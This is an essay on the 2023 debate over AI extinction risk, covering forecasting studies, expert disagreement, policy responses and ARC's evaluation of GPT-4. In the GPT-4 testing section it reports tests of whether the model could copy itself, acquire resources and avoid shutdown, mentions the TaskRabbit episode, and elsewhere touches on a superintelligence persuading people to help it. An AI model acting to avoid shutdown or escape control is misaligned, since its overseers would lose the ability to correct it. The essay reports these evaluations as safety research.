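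The organisers had hoped that debate would bring the experts and superforecasters together. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explained that the experts would supply knowledge and the superforecasters would supply skill at prediction, which should have produced good estimates. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, instead reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of argument and millions of words, with the largest disagreement over AI. They called it puzzling that people paid to persuade each other had failed to do so.

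Each group had a weakness. People often become experts on AI risk because they are already worried about it, and about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction risk as a priority. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, such as elections and wars, and that record is poor evidence that they can predict an unprecedented event decades away. Both groups stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

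The numbers may also have been less reliable than they looked. Grace pointed to an experiment in the same report. The institute showed people examples of very unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to estimate extinction risk in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in percentages. A drop of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million. Grace doubted that this undermined her own survey, because somebody whose real guess was one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. She is probably right, but the experiment still suggests that many people have no settled number in mind before they are asked.

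### Why the two camps disagreed

The institute then looked for the cause of the disagreement. In April and May 2023, while politicians were responding to the pause letter, it brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%.

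The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's mind, and concentrated on those that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether outside testers would report that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that question would have resolved only a small part of their disagreement.

Most of the disagreement seems to have come from the camps' different starting points. The sceptics argued that humanity has survived every previous technology, and they wanted strong evidence before expecting anything different. They also thought change would come slowly enough for people to respond. The concerned group thought the arrival of machines more capable than people had no useful precedent, so the record of survival did not reassure them. The camps were surprisingly close over a much longer period. The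 median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would have some very bad outcome within 1,000 years, including a large fall in population or human wellbeing, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. They differed far more about how soon AI could become dangerous than about whether it ever could. This study came out in March 2024, too late for the first round of political decisions.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's near-term forecasts against what had happened. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the AI progress that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. For example, experts had given AI systems an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given them 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

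Both groups therefore underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This weakens the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk to the extent that it depended on slow progress. It does not show that the experts' 3% was right, because someone can expect very capable machines and still think people will keep control of them.

### How OpenAI and outside experts tested GPT-4

The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 was closer to direct evidence than surveys and forecasts, which are opinions. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, testing and safeguards. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful results out of GPT-4 before its release. One was Andrew White, a chemical engineer who had been using early versions since September 2022, according to the University of Rochester's *Large language models could be the catalyst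 for a new era* (2023). OpenAI noted that taking part did not mean the experts endorsed its plans to release the model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, ran the test most relevant to loss of control. Its researchers wanted to know whether GPT-4 could keep itself running in the outside world by making money, copying itself to new servers and avoiding shutdown. They connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tried it on some of the tasks this would require, including making plans, setting up another language model on a server and hiring people online. The conversation with the TaskRabbit worker was part of this testing. The researchers found GPT-4 "ineffective" at surviving and spreading by itself.

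That result was reassuring about GPT-4 as it was in early 2023, because a model that cannot manage its own server could not overpower anyone. But the model was following instructions throughout, so ARC did not learn what it would try to do without instructions.

The conditions of the test also limited what it could show. ARC tested an earlier version of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI released. The released version could take in longer texts and was better at some problems. ARC's researchers also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks they were testing). A failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed with the testers' tools in the time they had, and somebody with better tools may do more with the same model. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a reliable judgement.

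The result was much weaker evidence about GPT-4's successors, because an early GPT-4's failure to copy itself does not show what models trained with more computing power could do. If GPT-4 had succeeded, officials would have had good reason to think that later models could copy themselves too. They still would not have known whether any model would do so unprompted, or whether people could stop it.

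Governments also had no part in the testing. OpenAI chose the testers, decided how much access to give them and published the summary. People outside the company could test the model only after it had finished training in August 2022, and training was the step that the pause letter's signatories wanted to halt.

According to the system card, OpenAI also asked expert forecasters what would reduce the risk that GPT-4's release would speed up the race between AI companies. Their suggestions included delaying the release by another six months. OpenAI published this advice on the day it released the model, eight days before the date on the pause letter.

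### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

If abilities improve steadily as developers add computing power, an official can use tests of the last few models to estimate what the next one will do. But if abilities appear without warning, the model that follows a harmless one may be dangerous, and the earlier tests might not show it.

Jason Wei and colleagues, many of them at Google, argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities appear without warning. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, successively larger versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores rose sharply.

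In April 2023 three researchers at Stanford, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer and that a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the marker gives credit only when every digit is correct, the chance of a correct answer is roughly p⁵:

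- When p is 50%, the model gets about 3% of the sums right.
- When p is 70%, it gets about 17% right.
- When p is 90%, it gets about 59% right.

The model's accuracy on each digit has improved in equal steps, but its score has gone from almost nothing to more than half. When the three researchers gave partial credit for nearly right answers, GPT-3's sudden jump in arithmetic became a fairly smooth climb. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under just two ways of marking, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

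Wei answered that people usually care about the strict score, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. He also thought it was easier to find a smooth measure after the jump than to choose the right one beforehand. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 partly supports both sides. The company had accurately predicted part of the model's performance, including its score on some programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but it admitted that other abilities were still hard to predict.

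The Stanford result was less encouraging for governments than for researchers, because a sudden jump in the strict score is still a sudden change in what people can do with the model. To copy itself to a new server, for example, a model must complete a long series of steps without a serious mistake. If there are ten steps and the model manages each one 70% of the time, it will complete all ten in fewer than 3% of attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed in about 60%. Officials who had read only that GPT-4 failed at the whole task would have had little idea which of these two models it resembled. They needed results for the individual steps across several generations of models, but in mid-2023 nobody had published such results for dangerous abilities.

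### A senator's post about chemistry

On 26 March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject and that it had "decided to teach itself, then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked". He warned that something was coming and that "we aren't ready".

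Researchers corrected him within hours. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told him every sentence in his description was incorrect. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* called nearly everything in the post wrong, although its headline made the same point as his last sentence.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT on text that included a great deal about chemistry, and predicting the next word of a chemistry text well requires some of the patterns that chemists know. OpenAI then trained the model further to give helpful answers and put it on the internet. The model did not choose what to learn or whether to share it.

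Murphy was nonetheless close to the truth, because no engineer had written rules of chemistry into the model, and its developers could not have listed in advance everything it would learn from the text. Wei and the Stanford researchers were arguing about this same uncertainty. The model's chemistry also interested chemists. Two months later White, who had helped test GPT-4, argued in a chemistry journal that large language models were the future of his field.

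The experts who spoke to Gizmodo called the senator's claims nonsense and warned that they could distract people from data regulation and algorithmic transparency. The experts were correcting a technical error, but they were also giving a view about which problems deserve a legislator's attention, and knowing how ChatGPT was trained does not settle that question. A legislator could have accepted everything they said about training and still worried about what the next model would learn.

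The correction also mattered for policy. A model learns from text that its developers collect, so they can leave out some of the most hazardous material or train the model to refuse certain questions. Murphy could have asked OpenAI whether it had done either. If ChatGPT had instead decided to learn chemistry, a legislator would have had no obvious way to stop it from learning something more dangerous.

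## Why non-experts could not settle a dispute between experts

Researchers could correct Senator Murphy within hours because specialists agreed about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, but they disagreed about whether AI might cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought it might. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them and was chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed the idea. A senator who consulted all three would have heard contradictory answers from people with similar qualifications.

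The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice in this position can reasonably trust one expert more than another. His novice has no opinion on the subject worth relying on, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to decide. Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals of their ability (including degrees and prizes), their interests and biases, and their track records.

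### Arguments, numbers, prizes and track records

Goldman called a claim "esoteric" if only experts can check it and "exoteric" if anyone can. A minister could follow the loss-of-control argument in outline, including the point that a system is more likely to reach its goal if nobody switches it off, but could not check whether training produces systems that act on this. The sceptics' case also contained both kinds of claim. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* called extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", partly because a superintelligence would run into many physical limits first. Anyone can see that a machine needs electricity, but even the experts could only reason about how far a superintelligence could get around such limits, perhaps by persuading people to help it.

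Goldman thought a novice could still learn something by watching a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other keeps failing to reply, the first probably knows more, although a listener can mistake polish for knowledge. In 2023 both sides could keep replying. Sceptics saw no obvious path from a program that predicts the next word to one that evades all human control, according to an essay in the science magazine Undark. Worried researchers could answer that such programs had just gained abilities nobody had predicted. Sceptics could reply that some of those jumps came from how researchers scored the tests, so a careful listener would have concluded that both sides knew the subject.

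Counting heads seems easier. More than 100 professors of AI had signed the extinction statement, but Goldman showed that extra believers add weight only if they are at least partly independent of one another. Let H be the claim that the danger is serious. If expert X already believes H, then the agreement of a second expert, Y, is further evidence only when

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

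Suppose a minister gives a hypothesis H a 10% chance of being true, and thinks each expert is three times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. After learning that one expert believes H, the minister should raise that chance to 25%. If a second expert reached the same view independently, it should rise to 50%, and with a third, to 75%. But if the other experts believe whatever the first one does, it should stay at 25%, however many of them there are.

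The signatories of the extinction statement were between these extremes. Many had read the same few authors, and Hinton and Bengio had known each other's work for decades. But Hinton had abandoned a long-held view, which suggests that he was not simply following his colleagues. The minister would have needed to ask the same questions about the sceptics.

Goldman accepted that a novice might be able to settle a dispute by counting experts if nearly all of them were on one side, but the AI Impacts survey had found a wide split. When experts are that divided, a smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent, but a novice seldom knows whether they are.

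Non-experts could not use the Turing Award to choose between its three winners, who had received it in the same year for the same work. The award also recognized their skill at building neural networks, which does not guarantee skill at predicting what future machines will do or how governments will respond. Credentials could at least show that a warning deserved a hearing. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) noted that Stuart Russell had given the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, which put him "a long way from the fringes". Huw Price is a philosopher and a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he had a side in this debate, but he acknowledged that both sides included major figures.

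Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. After enough correct predictions, a novice has good reason to trust the astronomer's next one. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had an excellent record of this kind, having worked on neural networks for years before most of their field took them up. But they shared that record, so it could not show a novice which of them to believe about the danger of AI. None of them had a record of predicting whether people would keep control of advanced machines, and nobody could safely test a prediction of extinction by waiting to see whether it came true. Hinton's change of mind was also a doubtful credential, because either his old view or his new one had to be wrong.

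A later reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that evidence about experts will reliably lead novices to a better justified judgement. That doubt applies to the 2023 dispute. A minister who worked through these four kinds of evidence would have had reason to take the warnings seriously, but very little basis for deciding that Hinton was right and LeCun wrong.

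### Who stood to gain

Outsiders can check experts' interests more easily than their arguments, which may be why so much of the public dispute was about interests. Goldman illustrated how much interests can matter with research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies.

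The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement linking their technology to human extinction, whereas drug companies tend to play down the dangers of their products. Seeming to speak against their own interests might have made them unusually credible, but critics argued that the warnings served the companies. One charge was regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to govern them. For example, if every developer of a powerful model needed a licence, a rich company could hire lawyers and testers to get one, but a small competitor might have to give up. The editors of Nature, whom Price quotes, wrote in June 2023 that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The Undark essay suggested that it costs a company far less to draw attention to a hypothetical threat than to deal with the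 harm its products already do.

These charges are not quite consistent, because capture requires strict rules and Nature's editors thought the warnings would lead to weak ones. Both could be true if the companies wanted strict rules for future models and few for the products they were already selling. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noted that within fifteen months Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. This is a reason to doubt his sincerity, but also a reason to doubt the capture charge, since a company that hoped to use regulation against its rivals would have less reason to resist it.

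Two reports by the news organisation Politico in 2023 extended the charge from companies to donors. One, about Washington, concerned Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) describes Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay for such posts. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, in the Washington Examiner,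 reports that Open Philanthropy had given $2.9 million in seed funding to the Horizon Institute, which placed fellows.

Politico's London report described "doomers" as shaping Rishi Sunak's plans for AI. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, made the related complaint that one of Sunak's AI advisers was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, an investment company whose backers included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of the founders of DeepMind. Sunak himself later applied to take a paid post at Anthropic, and ACOBA, the committee that vets jobs for former ministers, addressed the application in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025), but a job he took two years later does not show what influenced him in 2023.

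The reports showed that people who worried about extinction had paid for access to lawmakers, but not that the fellows gave bad advice or that lawmakers would otherwise have heard from no one with a stake in the issue. Lazzaro noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government on all subjects in 2022. When David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, repeated the charge in November 2025, Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern.

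People who defended the warnings also pointed out that many who signed the extinction statement were academics who owned no AI company. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had just left a well-paid job. This weakens the charge of self-interest but does not remove it, because academics want grants. Goldman warned that a research community may exaggerate its findings to attract money, and that outsiders would struggle to detect this. The sceptics had interests too. LeCun's employer gave its models away for others to build on, and strict licensing would have threatened that practice. Researchers who study discrimination compete for some of the same funds and attention as those who study extinction.

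Motives also cannot settle whether a claim is true. If Altman would have warned of extinction whether or not the danger was real, his warning is not evidence for or against the danger. In the example with the minister, Altman's testimony would leave the 10% unchanged. A sensible response to the charge was therefore to set aside the company heads' testimony and consider the rest of the case, which in 2023 was most of it.

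### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Some critics objected to the warnings whether or not they were sincere. The pause letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its listed authors were the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell who corrected Senator Murphy) and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had founded the DAIR research institute. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered attention to imagined "powerful digital minds".

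DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* located the danger in "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and asked for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna continued the argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Unlike those who warned of extinction, they could point to documented victims of harms such as wrongful arrest, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination.

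This objection depends on the claim that talk of extinction reduces the attention people give to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions several steps in that causal argument. For instance, critics said that extinction talk had increased hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about extinction.

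Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments:

- In February 2024 they recruited 3,000 Americans.
- In May 2024 they recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- In June 2024 they recruited 4,800 Americans.

They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated different outcomes on, for example, how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

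As expected, the catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In February they raised the capability rating for those harms too, by 0.18 points. In May they lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger June experiment did not reproduce that result, and people in every group in it thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

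This is good evidence that someone can worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination. But while a survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, a legislative committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend the same morning on hiring software. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines on members of the public, while critics were worried about a year of lobbying and news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention.

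American state legislators introduced 191 bills about AI in 2023, 440% more than the year before, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Fourteen became law. Many of the new laws dealt with present harms, such as police use of AI, automated profiling and deepfakes in political advertising. Talk of extinction did not stop this work, but it may have slowed it. Nobody knows how many bills there would have been if the spring's headlines had been about wrongful arrests instead of extinction.

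### From a small probability to an expected loss

A leader who could not tell which experts were right might have tried to avoid the question by asking whether the danger was worth acting on even if the sceptics' estimate was correct. Multiplying the forecasting tournament's two median estimates of extinction by 2100 by a world population of eight billion gives the expected number of deaths:

- The superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 30 million.
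- The AI experts' 3% gives 240 million.

An expected loss is an average over possible futures. On the superforecasters' estimate, AI kills everyone in about one future in 263. The calculation is crude, because many people alive today will have died of other causes by 2100, and it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. But an expected loss of 30 million deaths is a catastrophe by any normal standard of public policy. A government that cut the risk by a hundredth, from 0.38% to about 0.376%, would save about 300,000 lives on average.

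Price turned this reasoning into a rule, "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He compared AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, but its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. Price suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude standard for AI. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times higher, although a risk per flight and a risk per century are not really comparable. Price concluded that Nature's editors, who had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, would have needed extraordinary confidence to justify dismissing it.

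Price's rule is about whether to take a risk seriously. To decide what to do, a government also needs to know how much each policy would change the probability. The pause letter's signatories thought a halt would lower it, but a halt in the United States could raise it by letting a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. An increase of one tenth, from 0.38% to 0.418%, would mean three million more expected deaths. The tournament's estimates don't show whether a policy would save millions of lives or cause millions of deaths.

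The same multiplication can justify almost anything. Suppose a regulation delays new medicines and 80,000 people die as a result. It would still save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. But nobody in 2023 could have said whether a given regulation would lower the chance by that much, leave it alone or raise it. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands your wallet by threatening a harm so vast that even a minuscule chance of it outweighs the money. Price accepted that this was a reasonable worry in general, but replied that the probabilities claimed for AI were far from tiny and that people should consider who is making the claim. His reply is more convincing for a probability of 3% than for a figure that may have no solid basis.

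Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pressed that point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accepted that concrete evidence of an existential risk might come too late. But they wrote that governments have to set priorities and do not spend much time worrying about an alien invasion. In their view, putting a number on speculation made it look more reliable than it was. The experiment with "1 in X" estimates supports this view, since a shift as large as the one in the experiment would reduce 30 million expected deaths to about 30.

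Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that a single average can also mislead because it hides too much when the plausible values differ by factors of ten or a hundred. For example, a minister might think there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average is about 2%, which is not the risk in either case. If there is time, the minister would do better to find out which case is real before choosing an expensive policy.

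Doubt about the numbers is also a poor argument for doing nothing. Someone who thinks an estimate of 3% is too unreliable to justify restrictions cannot reject them by relying on an equally uncertain estimate of zero. Without usable probabilities, a government has to compare policies by what happens if each turns out to be a mistake.

### Acting early or waiting

Governments had faced a milder form of this choice with earlier technologies. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and it became known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Biden's complaint about social media is an example, since American politicians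 recognised the harm to teenagers only after most teenagers were using it.

The later International AI Safety Report applies the term "evidence dilemma" to the choice of when to act on AI. A government that acts before the evidence is strong risks adopting a useless or harmful policy, while one that waits for better evidence risks acting too late. With social media, governments could still act late, although the delay did harm. If the loss-of-control argument is right, they may not be able to do so with AI.

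Supporters of the precautionary argument say that when a harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, a lack of proof is no reason to postpone preventing it. They argue that a society should risk an unnecessary six-month pause because it could recover from one, but not from extinction.

This works well for measures that do little harm and are easy to reverse, but less well as measures become more drastic, because some precautions carry catastrophic risks of their own. Yudkowsky's halt is the clearest case, since bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. A cap on computing power could also require governments to monitor private companies for decades, and give whoever ran the system great power. Even a mistaken pause would have done some harm, since Biden was probably right that AI could help with disease.

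Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how other institutions act when one kind of error is worse than another. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price uses the comparison to argue that sceptics about AI risk should bear the heavier burden of proof. But an AI policy can resemble either institution. Paying for outside tests of the next model is like running a few extra tests on a patient with chest pains, and an official needs very little evidence to justify it. Threatening another country with an airstrike is more like convicting a defendant, and requires much more evidence.

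A government that could not tell whether Hinton or LeCun was right therefore still had reasonable options in mid-2023. It could question company leaders under oath, as Hogarth had proposed, require companies to report large training runs, or build its own team to test models. These measures would have helped if the danger was real, done little harm if it was not, and produced evidence for the next decision. But they might have been too little. Spending the year collecting evidence would have been the mistake the pause letter warned against if the next training run was already dangerous, as some of its signatories feared.

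### What officials thought, and what they had time to learn

Few surveys recorded what politicians believed before and after ChatGPT. Hatz and colleagues asked elected officials in American counties, towns and townships the same questions in spring 2022 (524 respondents) and in May and June 2023 (504 respondents). These officials did not decide national policy, but they were non-experts in public office.

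| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Overall effect of AI to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Overall effect of AI to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

In a year, opinion on AI's long-term effects went from an almost even split to a clear pessimistic majority. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but the second survey also coincided with the extinction statement and its publicity, and Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other influences. Most officials expected present harms to grow between 2025 and 2050. For example, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers.

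Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about the effects of AI but disagreed about policy. Democrats were more willing to support measures such as higher corporate taxes, wage subsidies and audits of hiring software. Better evidence about the danger might therefore have left much of the political disagreement in place.

The officials had become much more certain that government should regulate AI, but only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about it, and 52% did not. In the same survey, 57% thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to spend time on the subject.

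National politicians had more staff but also more to do. Congress had employed specialists at the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote reports for members of both parties. It stopped funding the office in 1995. Some states responded to the shortage of specialists in 2023 by setting up working groups to study AI. A senator who wanted help immediately could take on a fellow paid by Open Philanthropy or call one of the AI companies.

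## How leaders came to repeat the extinction warning, May to October 2023

On 30 March 2023, people in the White House briefing room laughed at a question about AI killing everyone. Eight weeks later, the British prime minister discussed "existential threats" with the heads of three AI companies. By mid-September, the president of the European Commission had read the extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament.

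Leaders' tone did change between May and October 2023. In their main speeches and documents, they often cited the extinction warning but did not estimate how likely extinction was. A policy announced just after the warning could have been planned months before, and leaders took only a few decisions that they might not have taken without the warning.

### Sunak's answers, 24 May to 12 June

In Britain the change began before the extinction statement. Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May, and they agreed a joint text, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). It records that "the PM and CEOs" discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The text does not show who raised existential threats or whether Sunak thought they were real. It also does not indicate how likely such threats were, though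 his ministers had called them "low probability" in March.

The executives agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team with £100 million of initial funding. Ministers wanted the taskforce to improve public services with AI as well as work on safety. The other safety measures discussed that day were voluntary, and Sunak still presented the March white paper as his policy.

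All three executives signed the extinction statement published six days later. Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that reports of an existential risk would concern people and that he wanted them "to be reassured" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). He had no evidence that the danger was small, so he could only assure people that the government was paying attention. On 31 May, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) reported that the government was still reluctant to pass laws regulating the industry or set up a new regulator.

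In early June, Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak who was helping to develop the taskforce, warned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", according to McGrath (2023), in *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*. Some headlines presented the two years as a deadline for saving humanity. Clifford then wrote on Twitter that the risks were real, but that experts held a wide range of views and the subject needed more nuance. He had described what AI might become capable of without predicting that it would happen, and a disaster that kills many people need not mean extinction.

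Sunak was in Washington that week to meet Biden. He told Sky News on 7 June that he would not "get into the business of scaremongering", and then said that "the creators themselves" had talked about risks "on a scale on parallel with nuclear war and pandemics". The signatories had wanted governments to give the risk from AI a similar priority to nuclear war and pandemics, but had not said that it was equally large. A government might reasonably give two dangers the same priority because one is more likely and the other would be worse.

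Later in the interview Sunak said that AI "poses risks, not just existential, but also risks as misuse". This was the closest he came in these weeks to calling the existential risk real himself. He was more guarded on 12 June at London Tech Week, an industry conference, when asked directly whether he believed in it. According to *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* (Hughes, 2023), he began with jobs and misuse by "bad actors". He then mentioned "capability overhang", meaning that AI may be able to do things its creators did not envisage, and said this led to risks that "some would call existential". He called that "obviously concerning" but did not say whether he agreed that the risks were existential.

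Hassabis, who had signed the statement and was also advising the government, spoke alongside him and said that high uncertainty and huge possible effects made the precautionary principle the right approach. To him, that meant to "proceed with exceptional care" while studying AI systems as they grew more powerful. The signatories of the pause letter had responded to similar uncertainty by calling for a six-month stop first.

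Other British politicians disagreed about how strongly to respond. Paul Scully, the technology minister, said people should not focus only on a "Terminator-style scenario", though he accepted that badly managed AI could create a "dystopia". Lucy Powell, the opposition's culture spokeswoman, criticised the government's "laissez-faire" approach and suggested licensing AI developers. Licensing would have let officials refuse a dangerous project, which nothing in Sunak's policy allowed them to do.

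By the time of the conference, the government had announced a major summit on AI for the autumn. This was the clearest British decision made after the extinction statement, since the white paper and the taskforce both came before it. The summit committed Britain to discussing the danger with others, but every company could keep training AI systems in the meantime.

### Washington and the company commitments

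The White House changed its words less. On 31 May, a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, whether the council took the extinction warning seriously. Kirby said the administration had taken both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously since coming into office, and he mentioned the meeting with company heads earlier that month. "There is promise, and there's peril," he added, and "we're taking this extremely seriously" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023).

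The official position had not changed since March, except that Kirby added one adverb to Jean-Pierre's "very seriously". Nobody laughed this time, according to the transcript, but this reporter had asked a plain question, whereas Doocy had asked his for effect. Kirby didn't name the danger or say how likely the council thought extinction was. The question came near the end of a 40-minute session that had mostly been about Ukraine and other foreign affairs.

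Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June. He compared AI with social media, which he said had shown the harm technology can do "without the right safeguards in place" (PBS, *Biden delivers remarks on artificial intelligence's risks and opportunities*). He had made much the same comparison in April, before Hinton left Google and before the extinction statement.

A month later the administration obtained something more definite. On 21 July seven companies accepted a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

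- Have their own staff and outside experts "red-team" new models, which means trying to make them do harmful things.
- Share information about dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards with governments and one another.
- Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and leaks.
- Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
- Develop watermarks or other means of identifying AI-generated sound and images.
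- Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests.
- Give priority to research on the risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
- Develop and deploy frontier AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Where the promises mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful" than any already released, and GPT-4 is the first released model they list. The pause letter's signatories had used nearly the same threshold, but they wanted companies to stop training models above it, while the White House asked companies to test such models and report the results. Neither group defined "more powerful". A company whose next model only equalled GPT-4 could say that the testing promise did not cover that model.

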